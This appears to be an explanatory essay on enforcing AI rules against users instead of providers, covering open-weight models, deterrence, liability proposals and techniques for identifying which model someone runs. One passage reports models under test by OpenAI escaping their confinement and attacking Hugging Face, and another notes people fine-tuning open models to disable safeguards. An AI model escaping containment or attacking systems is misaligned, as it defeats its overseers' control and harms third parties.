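# Enforcing AI rules against users instead of model providers

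## What it means to enforce AI rules against users

User-side enforcement, which some writers call demand-side enforcement, applies AI rules through duties or penalties on the people and organisations that use AI, instead of on the companies that make it. A user is any person or organisation that runs an AI model or uses a service built on one. A provider is whoever develops a model or supplies it to others. A law that makes a provider test its chatbot before release is provider-side regulation. A law that fines a bank for running an unapproved chatbot and a law that punishes a man for making a sexual deepfake of a colleague are both user-side enforcement, although they work very differently. Lawmakers turn to users mainly when the provider is hard to reach, either because the company is in another country or because it has published its model and anyone can run a private copy.

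### From chip maker to user

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into seven stages: chip designers and manufacturers, cloud companies that rent out computing power, suppliers of training data, model developers, companies that build applications on the models, platforms that distribute AI output (such as marketplaces and social networks), and end users. One company can occupy several stages. Google, for example, rents out computing power, trains the Gemini models and runs a chatbot on them.

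The number of firms varies enormously from stage to stage, which partly explains where regulators focus. Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, and a single company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leading chip factories use. Users, at the other end, are far too numerous for any agency to inspect one by one. Developers sit in between, and Curl and Rozenshtein call them a natural focal point for regulation because everything downstream depends on capabilities that they control. A security flaw in a base model can pass into every application built on it, so one repair at the source may prevent the need for thousands later. Developers also employ the people who know how to test the models. One law aimed at developers is California's SB 53, which lets the state's attorney general sue a developer for up to $1 million if it fails to report safety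 incidents or to follow its own safety framework.

MIT's *AI Governance Map*, which used a language model to classify about 1,000 governance documents, found that they target developers and deployers almost equally, which complicates the common claim that most AI rules bind developers. Most of those documents come from the US federal government, and MIT warns against treating them as representative of the world. The term "deployer" also covers different kinds of company. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, it includes both companies that put AI into products for the public and companies that use AI internally. The first kind supplies AI to others, so it belongs with the providers. Most rules could therefore still fall on suppliers even if developers and deployers are targeted equally.

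Rules for providers work as long as somebody can make the provider obey. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that ordinary legal enforcement requires an identifiable defendant inside the jurisdiction whom a court can force to pay or send to prison. A foreign developer with no office or assets in the country can ignore a fine. The authority may then try an intermediary, a firm between provider and user such as a cloud host, app store, model repository or payment company. Cloud hosts are attractive targets because they can cut off a customer at once, but pressure on an intermediary helps only if the user needs one.

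### Why no provider can recall an open-weight model

A model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that are set during training. Many providers keep this file on their own servers, where users send requests and receive answers. Providers of open-weight models instead publish the file, so anyone can download, change and run it.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can do with a model it hosts: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer, and withdraw the model altogether. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and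 outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm, so OpenAI restored the old version. It can't do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. The provider of an open-weight model can include a safety filter, but anyone with a copy can switch it off. People have also fine-tuned thousands of open text models (trained them further on new examples) specifically to disable their safeguards.

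The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, includes recall as a legal concept. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Once strangers have copied, renamed and altered an open-weight model, only the people who hold the copies can do any of this, so an order to recall the model becomes, in practice, a rule for users.

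Some technical tools still work after a model's weights are released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes methods for inferring which base model a variant descends from, and watermarks in the weights that stay recognisable after modification. These tools identify a model that an investigator already has, but they do not reveal where it is running.

These obstacles matter because open models are capable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones, and described Chinese developers as particularly important providers of open weights. The gap has been narrower in some dangerous areas. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found it only 1.2 percentage points behind its frontier closed model on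 a test of practical knowledge relevant to biological risks. A government outside China therefore often faces both obstacles at once, because the provider is abroad and domestic users have their own copies of the model. Open models also have real benefits. A hospital can run one on its own machines so that patient records never leave the building, but running it there also hides the model from a regulator.

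### Five kinds of rule for users

If a law bans possessing or running a model, a user who does either commits an offence, whatever the purpose. A law can instead ban a harmful use, which leaves people free to choose any model but punishes them for using it that way. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for instance, makes it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images of a person without their consent.

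A duty of care requires business users (organisations that use AI in their work) to take precautions. A bank might have to train its staff, keep logs for a regulator, and have a loan officer approve high-stakes decisions that a model recommends. Critics expect loan officers to approve the model's recommendations without checking them. The EU AI Act places such duties on "deployers", its term for business users, which excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The law firm Cooley reports that the EU has postponed its requirements for high-risk systems in fields such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027.

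A disclosure duty requires users to tell other people that AI was involved. Since 2 August 2026, deployers in the EU have had to disclose when they use AI to make a deepfake or to generate text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text is exempt if a human has properly reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, with lower limits for small firms. Providers, for their part, must put machine-readable marks in their systems' output, according to the European Commission.

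Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. An agency can refuse to buy products built on a certain model, or require its contractors to promise not to use one. Companies that don't comply lose the contract, and the agency can insist on an inspection before it pays, which police cannot do with the general public. These conditions apply only to those who sell to the state, although Curl and Rozenshtein expect some spillover as companies compete to meet federal agencies' standards.

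### A harmful act is not the same as a forbidden model

Punishing someone for using a noncompliant model differs from punishing someone for a harmful act committed with any model. A model is noncompliant if it lacks a required licence or approval, or if its provider has not met its legal duties. Suppose an accountant uses an unlicensed model to summarise a contract. The summary may be identical to one from a licensed model, and nobody is hurt or complains. To prove the breach, an authority has to find out which model the accountant used. A sexual deepfake, by contrast, has a victim who may go to the police, and the prosecutor does not have to prove which model produced it.

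The EU's newest prohibition penalizes users for the harmful act, but not for merely using a noncompliant system. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers both supply and use, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes, but the tests differ. According to Cooley, a provider breaks the law if the system exists to make such material, or if such material is a foreseeable, reproducible result of the system's design and reasonable safeguards are missing. A deployer breaks it only by using the system for the purpose of making such material. An advertising agency can therefore apparently go on making pictures of cars with an image generator that no provider may lawfully place on the EU market.

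The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also has harmful acts in mind when it argues for regulating the use of AI instead of its development. Its argument does not extend to penalties for running an unlicensed model, which need their own justification. One reason for such penalties is that they may take customers away from a provider that no court can reach. Another is that some models carry dangers whatever the user intends, such as a backdoor that someone planted during training.

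### When a penalty deters

A simple model of deterrence compares what a user gains by breaking a rule with what the user expects to lose. Write b for the gain, F for the penalty, and p for the detection probability, the chance that an authority discovers and penalises a given violation. The penalty deters when

p × F > b

Suppose a firm saves $200,000 a year by using a banned model and risks a $1 million fine. If p, the chance of being caught, is 5% a year, the expected fine is 0.05 × $1,000,000 = $50,000, a quarter of the saving. A firm that thinks only about money will keep using the model. For the ban to work, p must exceed b/F = $200,000 / $1,000,000 = 20%, so the authority has to catch more than one violator in five every year.

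It could instead leave p at 5% and raise the fine above $4 million, but a firm worth $500,000 can't pay that much, so it has little more to fear from a $4 million fine than from a $500,000 one. Reducing b also works, though people debating policy tend to forget it. If a lawful model becomes available that costs the firm only $40,000 a year more than the banned one, the original 5% chance of a $1 million fine is enough.

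Research on crime suggests that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, although in the formula doubling either the chance or the fine has the same effect. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reaches this conclusion in *Deterrence*, based on reviews of the evidence. He presents it as a refinement of an older principle about the certainty of punishment, because he attributes the effect to the certainty of being caught. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the US National Institute of Justice, calls the certainty of being caught "vastly more powerful" than the punishment.

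This evidence comes from criminal justice, and a company with a legal department may weigh an expected fine more deliberately than a burglar does. Curl and Rozenshtein still apply the finding to AI, and infer that money spent on monitoring may do more good than higher statutory penalties. They add that well-publicised cases may matter more for the fear they create in others than for their effect on the defendants, which makes sense if users act on their own estimate of p rather than its true value. Their advice on end users fits this finding less well, because it includes high statutory penalties. They also advise letting private parties sue alongside the government, which seems the better recommendation because more people would then look for violations.

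### The least-cost avoider

The inequality holds for any target. In tort law (the law of compensation for harm), the standard starting point for choosing the target is to put liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply and effectively. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider.

Curl and Rozenshtein apply the principle to a model that produces plausible but false medical information. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the application company could have added warnings, the platform that spread the text could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it before relying on it. Reasonable people will disagree about which of these steps would have cost least. Other cases are easier. When a system fails unpredictably, the companies that build it are probably best placed to prevent the failure. When a user sets out to do harm, the user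 can avoid the harm by not acting. For material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that joint and several liability may suit the whole production chain, which would let a victim recover the full sum from any party in it.

Under this principle, enforcement against a noncompliant model should fall first on the provider, because only the provider can obtain the licence or run the missing tests. It should shift towards users only when nobody can make the provider act, and only towards those who can tell what they are running. A bank can check a supplier against a published list in an afternoon, whereas a person chatting with a shop's assistant has no idea whose model is answering.

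User liability lets developers release general-purpose tools without answering for every abuse, but it tends to take effect only after the harm is done. Vague rules also deter legitimate users. Journalists may stop testing models for bias, and small businesses may drop useful automation rather than risk misreading the law.

### Detection, privacy and displacement

Every attempt to enforce a rule against users raises three questions. One is how likely an authority is to detect violations, which determines whether the threat of a fine deters users. To detect them, the authority can use anything from a company's purchase records to statistical tests of a model's output.

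Two rules with the same p can also differ greatly in how much detection intrudes on privacy. Reading a bank's contracts with its software suppliers exposes little about anyone, but reading employees' prompts may expose medical worries, clients' secrets or a reporter's sources. Finding a model on a home computer means searching the computer.

The last is displacement, which is a shift by users to offshore services, downloaded models or hidden channels in response to a rule. A user who moves from a hosted service to a private copy of a model is harder to catch and is no longer subject to any filters and monitoring the host ran. A ban can therefore reduce the use that an authority can count while making the remaining use more dangerous.

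## Proposals to regulate the use of AI instead of its development

The best-known case for moving responsibility from developers to users comes from people who build AI or invest in it. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), urges lawmakers to focus on how people use AI instead of how developers build it. In 2024, the AI researchers Jeremy Howard and Andrew Ng made similar arguments against SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of large models. Between them, they claim that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose tool, that existing law already covers most misuse, and that liability for developers favours large firms.

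Two hypothetical cases help test these claims. In one, a registered debt-relief company uses a chatbot to write thousands of letters promising savings it cannot deliver. In the other, someone nobody can identify uses a downloaded model to break into a hospital's network and wipe its systems, and patients die.

### What a developer can foresee

Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, compares a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser, whose makers also cannot prevent every harmful use. Ng (2024), in *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, gives the example of fake product reviews. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, banned them without targeting the companies whose models can write them. Ng doubts that a developer could train a model to refuse to write fake reviews, because the model would have to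 tell a spammer from a real customer who wants help with an honest review.

The debt-relief letters raise the same difficulty. They are fraudulent only if the company can't deliver the savings, and the developer can't tell whether it can because it never sees the company's accounts.

In the hospital case, by contrast, a developer can expect that somebody will attempt an attack, even if it can't know who or on which hospital, and it can test before release how much its model would help. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in this way for biological risks. The comparison with a word processor fails here because word processors don't find security flaws. Howell (2024), in *Regulating AI, Hypothetically and in Reality*, prefers a comparison with cars, since the law does not hold a carmaker liable when a suicide bomber drives one of its vehicles into a market. But Howell accepts that a carmaker must take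 care that its cars are safe for their intended purpose, so a developer would still have some duties under this analogy.

In a newer argument for regulating use, Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, hold that governments and companies should put guardrails around the use of current AI systems and its consequences because nobody can guarantee that the systems will act as people intend. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, conclude from the same unreliability that developers need rules. Their main evidence is an incident in the summer of 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their confinement and attacked Hugging Face. No outside user had access to the models yet, so a rule for customers would have made no difference. OpenAI was a user in the sense that it was running the models,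 but laws written for banks or deepfake makers would hardly cover a laboratory's experiments.

In *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, Howell (2026) takes the more moderate view that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models. After the summer's incidents, this view seems easier to defend than choosing one or the other.

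### What existing law covers, and who enforces it

Perault points out that fraud, civil rights violations and deceptive trade practices are unlawful whatever tool the offender uses, and that "there are no exceptions in the law for AI". A person who kills with a hammer is guilty of murder, and lawmakers have not responded by regulating how companies make hammers. Curl and Rozenshtein agree that much of existing law also applies when people use AI. A lawyer has to check citations whether they come from a legal database or a language model, and laws on hacking and defamation apply regardless of the software used.

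a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI* adds that "regulating development is a bank shot; regulating harm aims straight at the target". A government that wants less fraud can prosecute fraudsters, or it can make every company whose tool might help a fraudster write an assessment of that possibility. The second method reaches the fraudster only indirectly, if at all.

The firm proposes a rebuttable presumption of user liability. A court would begin by assuming that the person who prompted a model is responsible for its unlawful output. A plaintiff could overturn the assumption by showing that the developer was at fault, for instance by deliberately designing the product for wrongdoing. Otherwise the developer could often have the case dismissed before the expensive stage of gathering evidence.

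All this depends on somebody bringing cases against users. Perault suggests technical training for prosecutors and better sharing of information between agencies. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* goes further and asks Congress to:

- state explicitly that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust law apply when AI is involved;
- direct the Justice Department and other enforcement agencies to map how their powers work in AI cases, identify gaps and recommend specific repairs;
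- give agencies the money, staff and technical expertise to bring cases, with private partners supplying expertise where useful.

The roadmap doesn't estimate how much money or staff enforcement would need. This is a serious omission, because a16z warns that liability rules without enforcement become "paper tigers". a16z also concedes that it is easier to verify whether a developer has complied with a rule than to prosecute harmful conduct. A regulator with a small budget might reasonably take that as an argument for regulating developers.

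Existing law works well in the debt-relief case because the letters are evidence, disappointed customers complain, and the company has an address and a bank account. Hacking a hospital is also plainly illegal, but this helps little if the police cannot find the hacker, and creating a new offence would not help them do so.

Older laws also missed some harms. Nearly every US state has passed a law against sexual deepfakes, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, which suggests that legislators found existing law inadequate. Ng welcomed the DEFIANCE Act, a federal bill on the subject. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues more broadly that the US government keeps relying on laws written for other purposes and other industries. The paper compares this to programmers who keep patching bad code until they can no longer add anything to it,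 and it calls for Congress to set up a new expert agency. This argument is stronger for new kinds of harm than for fraud, which older laws already prohibit.

### Who can afford the liability

Howard warned that liability for the makers of general-purpose tools would mean that such tools could not be created "except by big businesses with well funded legal teams". Perault similarly argues that start-ups, unlike their larger rivals, cannot assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance. a16z, which invests in such start-ups, has a financial interest in the argument, but Curl and Rozenshtein also expect extensive testing requirements to favour large companies.

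If users are liable, they bear the cost, and many business users are smaller than the developers and know less about the models. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* endorses the objection that regulating use, which may sound friendlier to markets, often has a far broader scope than regulating models. A law on AI in hiring, for example, could bind every employer that uses it, while a law on the most advanced models binds a few developers.

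When several defendants are at fault, a16z wants each to pay only for its own share. If the hospital attack causes $10 million of damage and a court finds the attacker 80% at fault and the developer 20%, the developer pays $2 million. The victims lose the other $8 million unless the attacker is found and can pay. Under joint and several liability, they could collect the full $10 million from the developer. a16z's rule protects a start-up from paying for a stranger's crime, but leaves the victims with any loss the attacker doesn't cover. The choice between these rules matters much less in the debt-relief case, because the main wrongdoer can pay.

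### Acting where a few firms hold control

The size of the leading developers can also be a reason to regulate them. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) describe Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the dominant builders of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build applications. Such firms are few enough to watch, and Curl and Rozenshtein point out that they also have more capacity to comply and a reputation to lose.

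A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, proposes regulating large frontier AI developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or uses. US law already treats banks and insurers this way because their risky products change too quickly for product-by-product rules. Such a law would also address much of Howard's worry, since it could exempt small developers.

Open-weight models weaken this control because a person who downloads another developer's model is not a customer of the three firms, even if those firms dominate the sale of access. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where new providers can easily enter a market, rules that bind only the established firms may push activity towards less scrupulous providers. The hospital attacker in the example has already moved away from the established firms.

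Control over the leading developers could still give defenders time to prepare. If the best closed models are some months ahead of the best open ones, safeguards on the closed models keep their newest abilities from most attackers for about that long. A hospital could use those months to repair its systems, perhaps with the help of the same models. Curl and Rozenshtein recommend strengthening defences where possible. Defences can work even against attackers whom nobody can identify.

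### Three objections to user liability

Curl and Rozenshtein's main objection is that liability comes after the harm. Damages cannot revive a patient who has died or reverse an election. Victims also bear the loss first and must then seek compensation in courts that may be slow and expensive. This is hardest on people without lawyers and on large groups whose members each lost too little to sue.

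The objection applies to penalties imposed after harm occurs, but some rules on use take effect before then. Howard wanted regulation of AI in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, and such rules could require a hospital to check a system before using it on patients. These rules would do little about an outsider who attacks the hospital. The position of a16z is also less absolute than Perault's title implies. For the gravest dangers, it suggests that a federal office test the models themselves to see whether they can assist chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or evade human control.

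Offenders may also be anonymous or abroad. They can automate throwaway accounts, send traffic through foreign servers and use encryption. Even when investigators find a suspect, prosecutors have to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. The probability of punishment, p in the deterrence formula, may therefore be so close to zero that no penalty makes up for it. Someone who expects to die in the attack or who lives under a protective government may not fear the penalty.

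The remaining objection is that vague liability deters lawful use. Curl and Rozenshtein worry about artists who might give up legitimate remixes, as well as the journalists and small businesses already mentioned. a16z's preference for established law partly addresses this concern, because businesses know from long experience what counts as fraud. A new duty to use AI "responsibly" would give them much less guidance, and cautious users would probably change their behaviour more than fraudsters would.

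### Licences for users and checks by intermediaries

A more preventive approach would require people to have a licence to use advanced AI, as they do to drive a car. Applicants might take a five-to-twelve-hour online course on safe and ethical use and then pass an exam. Providers would have to check customers' licences, and both providers and users would face penalties for breaking the rules. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a related option for organisations, in which hospitals, financial firms or police forces would need accreditation or training before using high-risk systems.

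A licence might prevent careless mistakes, but the debt-relief company could pass the exam and keep lying. The authority could at least revoke its licence. No one would ask the hospital attacker for a licence, because the attacker runs a downloaded model. Licensing would mainly burden honest users of hosted services, who would have to identify themselves, and some would presumably switch to private copies to avoid this. Licensing makes more sense for business users in a few dangerous fields, whom regulators often inspect already.

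A proposal in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* would instead enforce rules on use through app stores, cloud hosts, payment systems and insurers. An app store can remove an abusive application, a payment company can stop serving its seller, and an insurer can refuse to cover a business that uses AI recklessly. The debt-relief company needs most of these services, so losing them could stop it sooner than a trial would.

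Curl and Rozenshtein see similar promise in online marketplaces and other platforms, which may be the last point where anyone can stop a harm. Someone who has learned from a model how to make a weapon still needs the ingredients, and a marketplace could verify the identities of people who buy certain chemicals. The number of transactions makes screening difficult. A marketplace that wrongly flags 0.1% of 2 billion lawful orders would hold up 2 million innocent purchases. Marketplaces also often can't tell whether AI played any part in an order, and determined buyers can go to a less regulated seller. The hospital attacker may need only a computer and the downloaded model, without making any purchase or payment that a platform could block.

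### Opposition to bans on models

Most advocates of regulating use want to punish harmful acts and would oppose a ban on running particular models. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that licensing and surveillance of models would concentrate power and probably do more harm than good. a16z defends its presumption of user liability partly because it would let developers keep releasing open-source models. The firm also wants government agencies to remain free to buy open-source tools where appropriate. Ng argues that the law should punish someone who makes a sexual deepfake whether they used an AI model or Microsoft Paint.

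On this view, a business that runs an unapproved model without harming anyone has done nothing wrong. That position is hard to reconcile with American proposals to ban Chinese models.

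## How an authority could find out which model someone uses

If a government bans a foreign model whose weights are free to download, an authority needs evidence that a particular person or company ran the model before it can penalise them. How much evidence exists depends mostly on where the model runs. One person may use the developer's chatbot, which runs abroad, a company may rent the model from a domestic cloud host, and someone else may run a downloaded copy at home.

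### A person using a foreign chatbot

The foreign provider has the fullest record of its users' activity, including their accounts, prompts and answers, but the authority is unlikely to get it. A domestic court usually can't compel the provider to hand it over, so the authority would have to ask the provider's government for legal assistance. That government has little reason to help another state punish the provider's customers.

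Domestic companies hold less detailed records. Encryption hides the prompts from a phone or internet company, but the company can usually see which service a customer connects to. A bank has a record of any paid subscription, and an app store records which account installed the app. In the United States, investigators can generally obtain names and payment details with a subpoena, a demand for documents that often needs no judge's approval. They generally need a warrant to read private messages, which requires convincing a judge that they are likely to find evidence of a crime.

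Even a complete set of these records may not identify the user or the model. A free account leaves no payment record, and a connection log may cover a whole household. If a shopping app passes its customers' questions to the banned model, the log shows only a connection to the shopping app.

### A company renting a model from a cloud host

A domestic host is much easier to question. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four record how many tokens (word fragments) each request uses and link requests to a customer's account. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google keeps its own for 60 or 90 days, depending on the model. Some customers can arrange for OpenAI to retain no content. The host's invoices will normally name the model, because prices differ between models. An authority can get the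 invoices with a subpoena or, in a regulated industry, by inspecting the customer.

The host has less evidence if the company rents bare servers and installs the model itself. The host's records show which chips the company rented, for how long and who paid, but normally not which software it ran. The evidence of which model the company uses is in its own code, contracts and emails.

A host may also not know who its customer really is. Ansari distinguishes a traceable login from the "know your customer" checks that banks carry out. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed such checks for cloud hosts. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes KYC AI Rules for IaaS* (2024), hosts would have had to identify their foreign customers and report transactions that could lead to the training of large AI models. The AGORA database of AI laws lists the rule as proposed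 and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the department's export control bureau, says the rule should stop Chinese companies and others from getting around chip restrictions by renting the chips remotely in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an export licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other listed countries. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centre operators therefore have to find out where their large customers and those customers' parent companies are headquartered.

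The proposal and the rule both concern who is renting the computers, but enforcing a ban on a model requires evidence of what the computers are running. Neither measure would reveal that a Texan firm was running a banned Chinese model on an American server.

### A person running a downloaded copy

A website that distributes a model may log the internet address of each download and, if the visitor has signed in, the account. An authority can demand these logs from a domestic website. When people share files directly with each other, investigators can sometimes join the exchange and note the addresses, as record companies did with people who shared music. But a download before the ban may have been lawful, and a download doesn't prove that anyone still uses the model. Someone who copies the file from a friend's drive leaves no download record.

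Once the model file is on a user's computer, the model can run offline, so no host has a log of its use. Ansari accepts that platform-based controls are less effective here. The remaining evidence is on the computer. Police usually need a warrant to search it, and to get one they need some reason to suspect that particular person.

### Identifying a model from its answers

If an authority can use a service, it can test the provider's claim about which model the service runs on. For example, if a company says its customer service chatbot runs on a lawful model, an inspector can ask the chatbot questions and compare its answers with those of known models.

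*Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identifies models using requests such as "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." Most models give the same few answers, but each also repeats some unusual ones. Parikh recorded how often each of 94 models gave each answer. To identify an unknown model, the method adds up the log probabilities of its answers under each of the 94 models and picks the model with the highest total. With forty answers, it named the exact model 92.5% of the time, compared with 1.1% by chance.

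A system prompt, the standing instructions that a business puts before a customer's question, lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Most business chatbots have one, so an inspector should expect the lower figures, although asking more questions recovers some of the lost accuracy. Parikh also spent $7.20 testing 96 access points to open models on the marketplace OpenRouter, and 92 matched the model they advertised. One that claimed to offer Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was serving Google's Gemma 4.

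The method always picks one of the 94 models, so it will misidentify a banned model that isn't among them. It can also show that two models answer alike without showing why. The American company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model, yet the closest match to its answers was Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Parikh cautions that this does not prove that one derives from the other. Based on such a match, a regulator could reasonably ask Writer for documents but shouldn't fine the company's customers.

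Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, tested a method for the easier task of checking whether a service offers the model it claims. When tuned to make both error rates equal, the method wrongly rejected 7.3% of honest claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones. Guessing a model's family, such as Qwen or Llama, from its nearest neighbour succeeded only 59.5% of the time.

Fine-tuned versions need a different test. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes one that sends a suspected copy and its possible parent the same random prompts, then checks whether the first tokens of their answers match significantly more often than those of unrelated models. On more than 600 models, 90 to 95% of the parent-copy links that the test reported were real, and it found 80 to 90% of the real links. However, the models were small (at most 4 billion parameters),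 and the test assumes that nobody is trying to defeat it.

Methods may also be less accurate outside the conditions they were developed in. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tried to recognise related models from the number of tokens a service counts in a given text. The method correctly classified all 12 pairs of models used to develop it. Of 12 new pairs, six produced too little data to judge, and the method recognised only two of the four related pairs among the rest. Image models can be even harder to identify. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) reports that heavily restyled versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 looked closest to Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 359 of 360 sets of images. If version 2.1 were illegal and version 1.5 lawful, an inspector relying on this test would wrongly accuse people using the restyled versions.

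### Tracing a modified model from its weights

An investigator who has the model file can compare the weights directly, which *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes as considerably more reliable than comparing outputs. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. *Spanner* (Ritch, 2026) measures the angle between mathematical representations of two models' layers. The angle is small for a model and its fine-tuned copy, and close to 90 degrees for unrelated models. With the threshold set to link 1% of unrelated pairs by mistake, the method recognised 98.8% of 83 known parent-and-child pairs, compared with 66.3% for a method based on outputs. Comparing 1,000 models of 8 billion parameters each would cost about $30 in computing, excluding downloads.

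This comparison cannot detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers without copying its weights. Ritch did not test the method against anyone deliberately hiding a model's origin. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether a ban on a model covers models distilled from it. If the ban covers them, investigators would need documents or witnesses to prove many cases.

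*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool designed to limit false accusations. It reports a match only when the probability is at least 90%, and calls anything from 50 to 90% suggestive. The paper cites a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group found a correlation of 0.927 between certain patterns in the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying. Unrelated models score about 0.3 to 0.7, and a court would need that comparison to interpret the figure.

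These methods use a fingerprint, which *AdaptPrint (2026)* defines as a signature that comes from a model's own characteristics. Watermarks are of little use against a provider that refuses to cooperate, because developers add them on purpose and, as Bruckner points out, an outside auditor can't add one to somebody else's model.

### Lists of the models inside a product

A company may not know which models its software contains. An AI bill of materials lists the models and other components in a product. The US cybersecurity agency CISA said in 2023 that ordinary software bills of materials should include AI models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the minimum information about AI that such a list should contain, in addition to the usual software entries. A recent House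 report on Chinese models puts some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running".

The G7 guidance is voluntary, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), the French agency ANSSI says it expects the guidance to change as the technology develops. If buyers or regulators demanded the lists, a bank could use them to check its suppliers' products for a banned model without reading anyone's prompts.

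But a list's accuracy depends on what the supplier knows. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a count in which more than 60% of the models on Hugging Face named no parent. Ritch checked 101 models that did name a parent. Two had weights that showed no relationship to it, and several others were closer to a different model. Honest suppliers can pass on such errors. A regulator could routinely ask for the lists and compare weights in a sample of products, which would also give suppliers a reason to check their entries.

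### Why a mass scan would mostly flag innocent people

Home users have no suppliers to audit, so a determined government might consider scanning every computer. Suppose a country has 100 million devices and 0.1% of them, or 100,000, run a banned model. A scan catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- correct flags: 0.95 × 100,000 = 95,000
- false flags: 0.01 × 99,900,000 = 999,000

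Only 95,000 of 1,094,000 flags are correct, or about 9%. In general, if r is the share of devices with the banned model, s the share of those that the scan catches and f the share of the others that it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = s × r / (s × r + f × (1 − r))

When very few devices hold a prohibited model, the share of flags that are correct depends mainly on how often the scan wrongly flags innocent devices. Catching 100% of the devices with a prohibited model instead of 95% would barely help. For 90% of the flags to be correct, the scan could wrongly flag only about one innocent device in 9,500.

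None of the methods above has shown such a low rate. Ritch reports results at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same as in this example. Bin Adil and Aamir had no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models, but a tool with a true rate of 1% would get that result about a third of the time. Looking for exact copies of a known file would cause far fewer false alarms but would miss modified versions.

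A second test could rule out some of the wrongly flagged devices. If it were as accurate as the first and the two tests' mistakes were unrelated, about 90% of the devices flagged twice would have the model. In practice, a harmless model that resembles the banned one could easily trigger both tests. The authority would also have to examine 999,000 innocent people's computers more closely.

The same scan's flags are much more likely to be correct in a group the authority already has reason to suspect. If 200 of 1,000 inspected firms use the model, the scan produces 190 correct flags and 8 false ones, so 96% of its flags are correct.

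### What monitoring costs in privacy

An authority can learn which model someone uses from an invoice or a usage record, without seeing the prompts. But hosts often keep prompts in their abuse logs, so a broad demand for logs would expose them too. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs. A law could limit the exposure by letting the authority demand the model's name, the dates and the account, and requiring a warrant for anything more.

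Scanning personal devices is far more intrusive. Software that can find a model on a disk can read other files too, and a later government could use it to look for something else. Everybody would lose privacy, including the 99.9% of device owners in the example who don't have the model. The loss would especially affect people who run a model at home because they don't want a company to have their data.

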